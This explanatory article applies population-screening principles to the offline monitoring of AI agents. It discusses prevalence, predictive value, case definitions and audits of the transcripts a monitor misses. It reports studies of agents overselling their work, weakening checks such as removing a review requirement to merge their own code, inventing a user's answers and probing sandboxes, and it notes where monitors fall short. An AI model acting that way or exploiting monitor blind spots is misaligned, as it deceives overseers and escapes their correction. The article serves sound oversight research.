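# Judging monitors of AI agents by the criteria used for population screening

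## What population screening and agent monitoring are

Population screening means testing a large group of people, most of them healthy, for a condition that only a few have. Newborn blood tests and mammography are examples. Health departments adopted screening on a large scale in the mid-twentieth century, and doctors have since abandoned many of the tests. AFMC's *Screening*, a chapter of a Canadian public health textbook, lists some of them. Urine dipsticks for kidney disease and airport temperature sensors for SARS were too unreliable, and breast self-examination had no effect on mortality.

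AI companies now run similar programmes to monitor their own AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by acting, for instance by running commands or editing files, rather than only answering as a chatbot does. Companies use agents for internal work that includes safety research and training new models. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the worry that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could use its access to this work to sabotage efforts to understand the risks it poses. So the companies have other AI models read the records of what agents did, nearly all of which show ordinary work, and pick out the suspicious ones for people to examine.

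### From an agent's action to a person's response

An engineer gives an agent a task, and the agent acts. The company stores a transcript of the run, which contains the instructions, any visible reasoning by the model, the actions and their results. A monitor, which may be an AI model or a simple rule, then scores how suspicious the transcript looks. If the score is above some threshold, the transcript becomes an alert. There are usually more alerts than people can read, so a second automated check, called a second-stage filter, discards some. A person reads the rest and decides which are truly concerning. Someone then has to respond to those, perhaps by withdrawing the agent's access or warning anyone its actions affected.

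All of this monitoring is offline, meaning that the review happens after the agent has acted. It can only shorten the time before somebody finds out about an action, whereas a live system could block it. Its value therefore depends on how much harm is still preventable when somebody finds out.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a pipeline of this kind. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own account, Anthropic has two offline monitors. One takes only what the agent wrote as input, and the other also takes the prompt. A second stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 transcripts a week to researchers to read. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

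The same design works for a one-off search. After finding four security incidents in transcripts where a model had internet access, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more. The first stage looked for simple signs such as web addresses and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again. This is some evidence that the search worked, but four known cases are little evidence of how well it would find unfamiliar kinds of incidents.

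An example with invented numbers illustrates the parts of a pipeline. Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts in a week, and ten contain the target behaviour, which is the conduct the monitor is meant to find. In practice, nobody would know the number of cases. The monitor flags 90% of the ten cases and 1% of the harmless transcripts. The filter then passes 80% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, and the reviewers have time for 50 transcripts. Since 999,990 transcripts are harmless, the monitor raises about 10,000 false alerts, which affect the reviewers' workload far more than the one missed case does.

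### Screening, diagnosis and surveillance

The classic text on screening is Wilson and Jungner's *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968), written for the World Health Organization. It adopts a 1951 American definition of screening as the "presumptive identification of unrecognized disease or defect" by tests that staff can apply rapidly. The identification is presumptive because the test separates people who probably have the disease from people who probably do not, and a doctor must then establish who is ill. An alert from a monitor is also presumptive. It is a reason to investigate, and a company that counted alerts as incidents would be treating a screening result as a diagnosis.

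The British definition, quoted on the *Screening* page of Scotland's public health observatory (ScotPHO), emphasises instead that the test should identify people "more likely to be helped than harmed by further tests or treatment", so it is not enough for a programme to find disease.

Diagnosis starts from a complaint. Newman and Kohn (2018), in *Screening tests*, prefer to define screening as testing people with "no known signs or symptoms" of a condition, with "known" included because some people have symptoms they do not recognise. The two activities differ mostly in how likely disease was before the test. An engineer who discovers that files have vanished and opens the agent's transcript to learn why is diagnosing, since something has plainly gone wrong and the transcript probably shows it. A monitor reading the same transcript among a million others has no prior sign of a problem. A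 prompt that works well in incident investigations is therefore likely to be less useful as a monitor, even if its accuracy on any given transcript stays the same.

In surveillance, epidemiologists watch rates across a population for a rise that may signal an outbreak. (Wilson and Jungner used "surveillance" in an older sense, for screening repeated at intervals.) A company does surveillance of its AI agents when it tracks the number of alerts per thousand transcripts. A jump in that rate when the company deploys a new model can show that something has changed, but not which transcript to open.

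Wilson and Jungner also distinguished screening from the epidemiological survey, which is done to learn how common a condition is and how it develops. They advised against combining the two, because screening requires a prior decision about what counts as disease, and a survey is often needed to make that decision. The advice seems to apply well to monitoring agents. People who want to know how often agents misbehave need to read a random sample of transcripts, because the alerts alone would show only the misbehaviour that the monitor can already detect.

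Screening may cover everyone or only a group at high risk. The UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence review criteria* (2013) set slightly different standards of evidence for screening high-risk groups, because randomised trials may be unfeasible or unethical in those groups. A company similarly focuses on high risk when it monitors agents on sensitive computing clusters more closely than agents that draft emails.

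### Four measures from one small table

Wilson and Jungner explained test accuracy with an example of 100 women. Twenty are anaemic, meaning that their blood's true haemoglobin content is 10 grams or less per 100 millilitres. Because the measurement is imprecise, the screeners count any reading up to 12 grams as positive.

| | Anaemic | Not anaemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 19 | 10 | 29 |
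| Test negative | 1 | 70 | 71 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

- **Prevalence** is the share of the group that has the condition: 20 of 100, or 20%. For a monitor, it is the share of transcripts that contain the target behaviour.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of real cases that the test finds: 19 of 20, or 95%.
- **Specificity** is the share of healthy people whom the test clears: 70 of 80, or 87.5%. The remaining 12.5% is the false-positive rate, which for a monitor is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags.
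- **Positive predictive value**, or PPV, is the share of positive results that are true: 19 of 29, or about 66%. For a monitor, it is the share of alerts that are real.

Lowering the cut-off to 10 grams reduces the false positives from ten to two, but the test then finds only 15 of the 20 anaemic women. Sensitivity drops to 75% and PPV rises to 88%. Setting a monitor's alert threshold involves the same trade-off between sensitivity and PPV.

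PPV, unlike sensitivity and specificity, depends on who takes the test. If 720 healthy women are added to the group and the cut-off returns to 12 grams, the test still finds 19 cases but now flags 100 healthy women. PPV falls to 16%, even though the test itself is no worse. In the invented week above, prevalence is one in 100,000, far lower than in either group of women.

Wilson and Jungner noticed that sensitivity and specificity make sense only if a case is something separate from a high score on the test. Many bodily measures, such as blood pressure, vary smoothly across the population with no distinct diseased group. If doctors define everyone above a cutoff as diseased, false positives cannot exist. A monitor that scores "suspiciousness" risks the same circularity unless someone has defined, independently of the score, what conduct counts as a case.

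### The ten principles and what later authors added

Wilson and Jungner drew up ten criteria for a worthwhile screening programme, which they called principles "for ease of description rather than from dogma". They thought perhaps the most important was that the disease could be treated. They used lung cancer as a cautionary example because, in at least one survey, patients whose cancer was caught early by X-ray did little better than patients who came in later with symptoms. They also thought a disease could be important without being common. Phenylketonuria, a metabolic disorder, is extremely rare, but they considered it worth screening for because the consequences are so serious if it isn't treated very early in life. This is relevant to monitors of AI agents because the problems they look for are mostly rare and potentially grave.

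They were more relaxed about errors than their successors, accepting a fairly high false-positive rate as long as the test missed very few cases. By contrast, the UK National Screening Committee's *What evidence supports the UK NSC to recommend screening* (2026) treats false positives, anxiety, unnecessary follow-up and overdiagnosis (detecting a condition that would never have caused harm) as inherent features of screening. Because a programme exposes so many healthy people to these harms, the committee asks for stronger evidence than it would for most other kinds of care.

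The UK National Screening Committee's *Criteria for a population screening programme* has twenty items. The committee wants randomised trials showing that the whole programme reduces illness or death, whereas Wilson and Jungner asked mainly for trials of early treatment. It wants cost-effective prevention to come first, and staff to be in place before the programme opens. It also says organisers should expect public pressure to screen more people, more often and with a more sensitive test, and should be able to defend their decisions scientifically.

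*Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process* (Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues, 2018) collected 41 published sets of principles, containing 367 distinct items, and condensed them to twelve principles. Six of the twelve concern the programme as a whole rather than the disease or the test, compared with three of Wilson and Jungner's ten. The shift toward the programme is fairly clear, but few experts endorsed the final list. Of the 56 invited, 18 answered the first round of questions and 12 the second. The review may also overstate the shift, since journals may favour articles that propose changes over those that defend the original principles.

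Wilson and Jungner wrote for health departments, and the later authors wrote for health services, so the right-hand column below is an inference from the structure that screening and monitoring share.

| Origin | Principle in medicine | Question about a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Jungner, 1 | The condition is an important health problem | Would the target behaviour do serious harm, even if it is rare? |
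| Wilson and Jungner, 2 | There is an accepted treatment | Once a reviewer confirms a case, can the company do anything that reduces the harm? |
| Wilson and Jungner, 3 | Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | Are there enough reviewers, with the access to investigate and the authority to act? |
| Wilson and Jungner, 4 | There is a recognisable latent or early stage | Does the behaviour leave traces in the transcript before the worst of the harm? |
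| Wilson and Jungner, 5 | There is a suitable test | Does the monitor flag most real cases and few harmless transcripts, at a price that permits wide use? |
| Wilson and Jungner, 6 | The test is acceptable to the population | Do the people whose work appears in the transcripts accept that a monitor and reviewers will read it? |
| Wilson and Jungner, 7 | Doctors understand the natural history of the condition | How often does a minor violation lead to something worse, and how often to nothing? |
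| Wilson and Jungner, 8 | There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | Have reviewers settled in advance what counts as a case and what to do with borderline ones? |
| Wilson and Jungner, 9 | The cost is in balance with other medical spending | Would the same money and staff time prevent more harm if the company spent them elsewhere? |
| Wilson and Jungner, 10 | Case-finding is a continuing process | Does monitoring continue, and does someone retest it when the agents change? |
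| UK National Screening Committee | Cost-effective prevention comes first | Has the company already removed the permissions that its agents do not need? |
| UK National Screening Committee | Trials show that the programme reduces illness or death | Has anyone compared outcomes with and without the monitoring, beyond counting detections? |
| UK National Screening Committee | Organisers anticipate pressure to widen screening | After an incident, who decides whether to lower the alert threshold, and on what evidence? |
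| Dobrow and colleagues | Organisers can define and reach the target population | Which agents should the monitor cover, and does it receive their transcripts? |
| Dobrow and colleagues | Overall benefit outweighs harm | Is the harm prevented worth the false alerts, the false reassurance and the cases that would have come to nothing? |
| Dobrow and colleagues | The programme has goals and tracks its performance | Does someone measure the whole pipeline, reviewers included, against a target? |

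Screening criteria fit agent monitoring least well where they put the patient first. The UK National Screening Committee will not consider a programme that offers the screened individual no prospect of benefit. Catching an agent doesn't benefit the agent, but it does benefit the company and anyone its agents could harm. In this respect, screening for contagious disease is a closer precedent than screening for cancer. Wilson and Jungner recount that health authorities introduced mass chest X-rays mainly to stop tuberculosis from spreading, and that the health of the person being X-rayed was a secondary aim.

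### Earlier attempts to carry the reasoning across

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) borrows from public health more explicitly than most writing on AI oversight. Its proposal covers professionals who consult an AI system, such as a loan officer asking whether to approve a mortgage, rather than agents working on their own. A language model would reduce each exchange to eight standard fields, including scores for how well the advice fits the evidence and the institution's policy, and analysts would look for patterns across thousands of exchanges. This is a concept paper, so later studies would need to test whether the scores predict real outcomes.

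Tempest-Walters calls the framework analogous to epidemiology rather than a form of it, chiefly because the measuring instrument and the thing it measures are the same class of system. That reservation applies at least as strongly to monitors. Unlike an X-ray machine, which does not share a tumour's weaknesses, a monitor from the same family of models as the agent may well share the agent's, and could miss the very conduct the agent is prone to.

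Vera Wilde, a long-time critic of polygraph tests who writes as wildetruth, makes a more general argument in *Can AI Break the (Mathematical) Law?* Wilde groups together programmes that search whole populations for rare problems: polygraphs, mammography, plagiarism checks on student essays, and Chat Control, a scheme for scanning private messages. Most of the available cues are only probabilistic, so a test that rarely misses a case will also flag many innocent people. When the problem is rare, they will far outnumber the real cases it flags. In one collection of breast ultrasound exams that Wilde cites, 26,843 of the 28,914 exams that led to a biopsy turned out benign. Better technology can reduce both missed cases and false alarms by picking out more of the signal, but it cannot remove the trade-off between them.

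Monitors of AI agents are not on Wilde's list, but they fit its description. Wilde's pessimism may not apply to them, though. Wilde holds that such programmes are bound to fail when rarity, uncertainty and harm from the screening itself come together, but the amount of harm varies a great deal. A second look at a transcript takes staff time and some privacy, while a biopsy is considerably more harmful. The phenylketonuria case also suggests that rarity alone is a poor guide to whether a programme will fail.

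Wilde's later essay, *Multiverse Policy Analysis*, softens the verdict by treating the sorting of people into positives and negatives as only one of four ways in which a screening programme has effects. People also change their behaviour because they know about the test, either complying with it or evading it. The encounter can draw out information that the test does not measure, as when a frightened suspect confesses during a fake lie detector test. And the programme takes money and attention from other work. Wilde thinks this may explain why statisticians call such programmes futile while practitioners insist that they save lives, since each group may be right about a different mechanism. The effect on behaviour could also matter for AI agents because, unlike a tumour, a model that can tell when it is under observation might behave better, or might learn what a monitor overlooks.

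Wilde uses the term "validation problem" for the difficulty of checking decisions against the truth. Danish doctors who prescribe antibiotics for a suspected urinary infection get a laboratory result about three days later, so researchers can check every decision. Lie detection has no equivalent, and may never have one. Agent monitoring falls between these cases. GovAI describes how companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they have constructed to contain harmful actions. The companies know the right answers for these transcripts, but the transcripts cover only the misbehaviour that somebody thought to include.

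## Define the behaviour and estimate how common it is

"Misbehaviour" has no single prevalence, because the word covers both things agents do every day and things they almost never do. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the AI research organisation Transluce looked for two kinds of conduct in real sessions with coding agents, which are AI agents that write and run software. Overselling means the agent tells the user its work is more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. Monitor evasion means the agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission. Among sessions from open-source developers, 34.7% contained overselling and 14.7% contained monitor evasion. Severe cases were much rarer, at 1.8% and 1.9% respectively.

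More serious behaviour is even rarer. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The incidents involved six runs, according to the security news site CyberScoop, or about 4 in every 100,000.

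So a company that asks its monitor to flag anything suspicious will probably get mostly trivial alerts, even if the monitor makes no mistakes. The open-source sessions had about 18 mild cases of overselling for every severe one. The monitor's PPV would look excellent because nearly every alert would be a real case, but reviewers would still spend most of their time on exaggerated progress reports. The invented week, with ten cases in 1,000,000 transcripts, is realistic only for severe cases.

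### Writing a case definition

A case definition lists facts that a reader could check in the transcript without knowing the monitor's score. Transluce's rubric for monitor evasion is a good model. The reader first looks for a check on the agent's work, such as a required code review or a test that runs automatically before the agent can save its code. The check must apply to this work, and the agent's opinion that it is irrelevant doesn't count. Next, the reader looks for an act that weakened the check, such as deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code. Finally, the user must not have authorised that act. A "yes" counts as authorisation if the agent had just explained which check it wanted to skip, but "just get it done" doesn't.

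What a definition excludes can greatly change the estimate of how common a behaviour is. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions and counted a misalignment episode only if the developer had visibly objected. A first pass by an AI model proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second pass rejected nearly half. Some of the rejected episodes involved conduct that the developer had not minded. In others, the model had assumed that the agent skipped a step because the log didn't show it. When the researchers removed their list of such mistakes from the second pass's instructions, the share of episodes kept rose from 56% to 74%. They read 30 of the extra episodes and judged 27 false.

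A monitor is supposed to find behaviour that nobody has noticed, so counting only what developers objected to would be a poor rule for it, though the rule makes sense in a study of users' frustrations. The choice of rule may change the estimate a lot. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reporting, which is similar to overselling, in at most 18% of sessions, about half the rate Transluce found for overselling. The two studies covered different sessions, so the definitions probably explain only part of the gap.

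A definition should also state whether an agent that repairs the damage still counts as a case. Transluce judges each transcript at its worst point, so an agent that switches a check off and later restores it does count. The definition also needs a unit, such as the episode or the session. Tang and colleagues found 11 episodes of hard-to-reverse damage, which are 0.07% of all episodes but at most 0.05% of sessions, and the two figures are easy to confuse.

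Severity is a separate judgement from whether the behaviour occurred. Tang and colleagues grade it by damage. In 90.5% of episodes the agent cost the developer only effort or trust, and in 8.4% it did damage that was easy to reverse. The hard-to-reverse cases included an agent that deleted work the developer had not yet saved to the project's history. Transluce also considers how blatant the conduct was, and calls a case severe if either the consequences or the flagrancy is serious enough. Three of its examples show how this works:

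- An agent wanted to merge code into a project's main version, which required another person's approval. It removed the requirement, merged the code and put the requirement back, and the code went live automatically. This was severe on both counts.
- Another agent saved its code with an option that skips automatic checks, and then submitted the code for human review. This was a case of monitor evasion but not a severe one, since a person could still stop the code.
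- A third agent put sixteen questions to its user through a broken tool that returned only blanks. It invented the answers and recorded them as the user's decisions. The user noticed, so little harm followed, but Transluce counted this as severe overselling because it was so flagrant.

Recording consequences and flagrancy separately seems better for a monitoring programme. A flagrant act that does no damage suggests a problem with the model, whereas serious damage from an honest mistake suggests that the agent had more access than it needed. The levels below are an example for one behaviour, bypassing a check, and reviewers would also mark whether each act was flagrant.

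| Level | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None so far, because a person still reviews the work | The agent skips automatic tests, then submits its code for review |
| 2 | Unreviewed work takes effect, but staff can undo it | The agent removes a review requirement and merges its own code |
| 3 | The damage is hard to undo or falls on outsiders | The agent forces through a change that deletes customers' data |

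The levels are based on where the work ended up because vaguer judgements of severity are unreliable. In the study by Tang and colleagues, the AI judge matched the experts' severity label only 64% of the time, its worst result on any of the six labels, and even the two experts often disagreed. Rates of severe conduct therefore depend on the least reliable label. Transluce's judges treat anything unknown as not severe, which reduces false alarms but probably undercounts severe cases where the transcript ends before the consequences appear.

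### The study of 8,600 transcripts

Transluce took its transcripts from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents, and from its own staff's use of such agents.

To build a judge for each behaviour, the researchers gave the model Claude Fable a plain description, some annotated transcripts and examples of good rubrics for other behaviours. Claude Fable wrote a detailed rubric, which they edited by hand, and Claude Opus 5 used it to judge transcripts. The researchers tested the rubric on 100 randomly chosen transcripts, read some of those judged severe, compared the verdicts with a small hand-labelled set and revised the rubric. For every case flagged as severe, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then wrote the best argument that the behaviour was absent and decided whether the original verdict should stand. The researchers read the disagreements and revised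 the rubric again.

| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The often-quoted figure of about 2% thus describes one group of users. The 1.9% corresponds to about 95 sessions, and 41 of the severe cases came from a single user, perhaps because that user's instructions gave agents unusually explicit review rules to break. Without those 41 cases, the rate would be about 1.1%.

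Many sessions contain no check, so monitor evasion cannot occur in them. Counting them in the denominator is a little like including men in a rate of cervical cancer. A company would learn more from the rate among sessions where a check applied. It could then tell whether evasion rose because agents were evading checks more often or only because staff had added more checks.

Differences between models are also hard to interpret. Transluce found overselling in 62.2% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.4% with Claude Opus 4.7, but these percentages come from only 37 and 46 sessions, and developers use different models for different tasks. Comparisons between companies would also need a shared definition. Tempest-Walters points to a precedent in medicine, where researchers could reliably link cholesterol to heart disease only after a US programme gave more than 500 laboratories a common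 reference method.

The checks on the judges mostly targeted false positives among severe cases. This makes the severe cases more believable but gives little idea of how many the judges missed. Transluce found lies by omission particularly hard to spot, because a judge has to check the whole transcript to be sure that something never happened. In one example, an agent called code ready to merge without having started the required reviews.

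### Natural history: do mild cases lead to grave ones?

Wilson and Jungner wanted doctors to understand a condition's natural history, meaning how it develops if nobody intervenes. Screening for an early stage makes sense only if that stage often leads to something worse. The same applies to the level 1 cases in the table above. An alert about a skipped test is an early warning if agents that skip tests often go on to delete data. Otherwise, it is mostly extra work for reviewers.

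There is some evidence that misconduct persists. Tang and colleagues found misalignment in 51.9% of sessions that came right after a session with misalignment on the same project, compared with 33.6% of those that came after a session without any. But adjacent sessions usually share a developer, a codebase and instructions, so a confusing project could cause misalignment in both without one episode leading to the other. The comparison also doesn't show that episodes become more severe.

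Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, studied the question with a cohort, the method epidemiologists used to link smoking to disease. A cohort study follows a defined group over time and records what each member does before the outcome of interest occurs. Here, each agent corresponds to a person, its underlying model to genetic makeup, and the number of tasks it has completed to age. Researchers assign the tasks but don't tell the agents how to behave, because an agent told to be curious would only show that it follows instructions.

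The study included 200 agents, built on nine models from five developers. Each agent did the same 18 data-analysis tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment made to resemble an ordinary computer, and kept a notebook that carried over between tasks. The instructions listed the files each task needed and said that the other files in the folder were not part of the task, but did not forbid opening them.

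Jiang and Colditz called it curiosity when an agent opened one of those other files, and probing when an agent went beyond its folder, for instance by searching the system, trying something the sandbox blocked or using private information it had found. They inferred nothing about intent. Fixed rules scored every command, and a separate AI rater agreed with the rules on more than 98% of tasks for both behaviours.

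All 3,600 tasks were completed. Agents showed curiosity in 834 (23%) and probed in 641 (18%). Once an agent had shown curiosity in a task, its odds of probing were 1.96 times those of an agent that had not, after adjustment for the model, the task and how far into the task the agent was. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.08 to 3.55, so the true association could be anywhere from very weak to quite strong.

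Curiosity became less common with experience, falling from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the other twelve, while probing stayed at 17% to 19% throughout. If curiosity causes probing, Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity, perhaps by limiting which files agents can open, would avoid about a quarter of probing events (interval 5% to 38%).

Probing may not be a cause, however. Two agents on the same model can accumulate different notes, and something in an agent's notes could encourage both behaviours. Only 72 of the 200 agents ever probed, and they did so in about nine of their 18 tasks on average, so probing looks more like a stable habit of certain agents than a condition that develops over time.

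The 18% rate comes from one set of tasks in one artificial environment, and Jiang and Colditz say that deployed agents may behave differently. Their definition of probing also covers both listing a neighbouring folder and misusing private data. The study therefore shows that one mild behaviour often precedes a somewhat broader one, but not how often either leads to harm. A company could study that with its own transcripts by recording severity levels and following the same agents or projects over months.

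### Correcting the flagged share

Flagged transcripts are easy to count, but the flagged share is not the prevalence. It mixes real cases that the monitor caught with harmless transcripts that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives a correction that works for any imperfect test:

**prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)**

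According to Anthropic's April 2026 risk report for its model Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's offline monitors flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it covered. If this monitor had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1.0%, the prevalence would be 0.2 / 89, or about 0.22%. If the false-positive rate were 1.2%, the prevalence would be zero, and every alert would be false.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated prevalence | Cases per 1,000,000 transcripts |
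|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.45% | about 4,500 |
| 1.0% | 0.22% | about 2,200 |
| 1.1% | 0.11% | about 1,100 |
| 1.2% | 0 | 0 |

The estimate depends much less on sensitivity than on the false-positive rate. Reducing sensitivity from 90% to 70% raises the estimate in the second row only from 0.22% to 0.29%. The false-positive rate is hard to measure accurately enough. If the monitor flagged 100 of 10,000 transcripts known to be harmless, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.8% to 1.2%, which is the whole range of the table. A measured rate above 1.2% would give a negative prevalence, which would suggest that the test transcripts were unlike the real traffic or that the sample was unrepresentative by chance.

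The correction also applies to the Transluce figures. If the judge caught 90% of the truly severe sessions and wrongly labelled even 1% of the others severe, the estimate for severe monitor evasion would fall from 1.9% to about 1.0%. The sceptical second model may well have kept false positives below 1%, but Transluce gives no error rates to confirm this.

Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, applied this correction to AI judges that decided whether language models' answers endorsed authoritarian views. They estimated the judges' error rates from answers that people had labelled, then repeatedly resampled both those labels and the models' answers, and found that the result varied a lot. For DeepSeek V3.2, the corrected rate on one of the tests was 16.7%, with an interval from 7.4% to 35.7%. Anyone who reports a corrected prevalence should include this kind of interval, because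 treating the error rates as exactly known makes the estimate look far more precise than it is.

The correction fails altogether when the conduct is rare. In the invented week, the monitor flags about 1.0009% of transcripts, compared with 1.0000% if there were no cases. To measure the false-positive rate precisely enough to detect that difference with any confidence, the company would have to test the monitor on about 500 million harmless transcripts.

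### When a search finds nothing

Suppose staff read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find no cases. The prevalence might be zero, or the sample might have missed the cases that exist. If the true prevalence is p, the chance that N random transcripts contain no cases is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 transcripts with no cases, the 95% upper bound on prevalence is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

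In a week with 1,000,000 transcripts, 0.1% is 1,000 cases. To lower the bound to ten cases a week, staff would have to read 300,000 transcripts and find no cases. The rule also applies to validation exercises. In the study by Jiang and Colditz, a human reviewer agreed with the automatic scoring on all 50 tasks, but this result is compatible with disagreement on up to about 6% of tasks.

The 3/N bound covers only cases that the search would have recognised, so it must be divided by sensitivity, giving 3 / (N × sensitivity). A sensitivity of 90% raises the bound only slightly. But if readers notice only three in ten cases of some subtle kind of sabotage, the upper bound on prevalence from 3,000 clean transcripts is about 0.33% instead of 0.1%. If readers would never recognise the sabotage, finding none puts no limit on how common it is.

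Transluce reports severe monitor evasion in 0.0% of 3,671 of its own sessions. If that means no cases (a single one would also round to 0.0%), the upper bound on the true rate is about 0.08%, or 0.16% if the judge catches only half of them. Both figures are far below the 1.9% in SWE-chat, so the difference between the two groups is very unlikely to be chance. However, these bounds assume independent transcripts, and sessions from the same few people are not fully independent.

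### Auditing transcripts that the monitor did not flag

To estimate how much the monitor misses, reviewers can read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. For example, a monitor might flag 10,000 of 1,000,000 transcripts for a behaviour much more common than the one in the invented week. Staff read 300 of the alerts and find six real cases, or 2%, which suggests about 200 cases among all the alerts. They then read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and find three cases. That is only 0.1%, but there are 990,000 unflagged transcripts, so it suggests about 990 more cases. By these estimates, the monitor flagged about 200 of 1,190 cases, a sensitivity of around 17%.

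Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, so the number of missed cases could be anywhere from about 200 to 2,900. Even so, the company would have learned that its count of confirmed alerts was probably a large underestimate of the number of cases. An audit is more precise for a behaviour as common as severe evasion in SWE-chat. Finding 19 cases in 1,000 random transcripts would put the prevalence between about 1.2% and 2.9%. If there were only ten cases, as in the invented week, an audit of any practical size would almost certainly find none and could only rule out there being thousands.

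Reviewers should see flagged and unflagged transcripts mixed together, without knowing which are which, because they may read a transcript less carefully if they expect it to be harmless. Reviewers can also sample more heavily from agents with dangerous permissions, as long as they weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

Anthropic has done something similar for the models that monitor its training runs and score its behavioural tests. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random or by other methods that did not depend on a model's score. They report that they did not find "many important false negatives". This is reassuring, but nobody outside the company can calculate an upper bound without knowing how many transcripts the researchers read and how many misses they found.

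An audit also misses any transcripts that the company doesn't know to include. Anthropic used an AI agent to search for cybersecurity runs in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found 141,000 runs but missed a set that contained a fourth incident, so no random sample of the 141,000 could have included that incident. Anthropic found the missing runs in August 2026 while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator.

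## Test how accurate the monitor is

The false-positive rate is easier to measure than sensitivity. Nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, so the share of it that a monitor flags in a normal week is close enough to the false-positive rate for planning the workload. Measuring sensitivity requires real cases. Even if the company in the invented week knew about all ten cases and saw that its monitor had flagged nine, the sample would be so small that the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55% to 99.7%. Companies therefore test their monitors mostly on cases they have made themselves, plus the few real ones they know about.

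### Where test cases come from

Most test cases are constructed transcripts. Researchers may ask a model to write the record of an agent doing something dangerous, or give a real agent an ordinary task along with a harmful one and record what it does. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,010 test cases, half of them harmless. Each example of misbehaviour has a harmless counterpart that responds to the same request, so a monitor can't score well just by recognising which requests tend to go wrong.

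Of 22 AI models tested as monitors, the best missed less than 10% of the misbehaviour and the worst missed about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54). A sensitivity figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect sensitivity.

One way to compare monitors is to hold the false-positive rate fixed. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports how many harmful transcripts each monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of the harmless ones. That limit is reasonable for research, but in the invented week a 10% rate would mean about 100,000 false alerts. A company needs to know the monitor's sensitivity at the threshold the company uses, and that sensitivity will usually be lower.

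Pramod and colleagues also recorded where each monitor first flagged a transcript. For one of the two kinds of misuse they studied, monitors were good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones but poor at locating the harm, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of its goal. In offline monitoring, a late flag still counts as a detection, but an early one may be luck and could send a reviewer to the wrong part of a long transcript.

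Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave, and call them "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology laboratories. Nobody scripts the individual actions of such a model, so its transcripts may be more natural than invented ones. But the researchers still choose which goal the model has and how strongly it conceals that goal. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, used three versions of an older Claude model that researchers had trained to undermine the company but had not explicitly trained to conceal this.

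Past incidents are the most realistic cases, but there are few of them, and somebody had to notice each one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to find cheating in its tests of AI models and estimated the monitor's miss rate from examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand. It treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss other instances. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for giving outside evaluators access to AI companies, reports that Anthropic's monitor of its training runs reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks, which are tricks that let a model score highly without doing the task properly. The rate for unknown hacks could be quite different.

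### Spectrum bias: test cases that are too easy

In medical research, spectrum bias is the error that arises when the cases in a trial differ from those the test will be used on in practice, usually by being easier. A cancer test will look excellent if researchers try it on patients with large tumours and on healthy students. But in a screening programme, most tumours are small and many people without cancer have other conditions that resemble it.

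Like a large tumour, a transcript in which an AI agent writes that it intends to sabotage a study and then does so is easy to detect. A monitor might catch every transcript like this and still miss an agent that reports a weak result as a strong one without stating its intent. The harmless test cases can also be too easy. If they are all short coding tasks, the company won't learn how often the monitor wrongly flags an engineer's authorised security test.

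Yang and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a small model as a monitor. Before training, it missed 59% of the cases in which a model had written insecure code. After training on such cases, it missed none, and its false-alarm rate was only 3%. But the same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in code, where a model exploits a loophole in how its work is judged. Testing it only on insecure code would not have revealed this weakness. Training on all the available kinds of misbehaviour didn't fix it. The resulting monitor missed 70% of unfamiliar specification gaming, compared with 49% for the untrained model.

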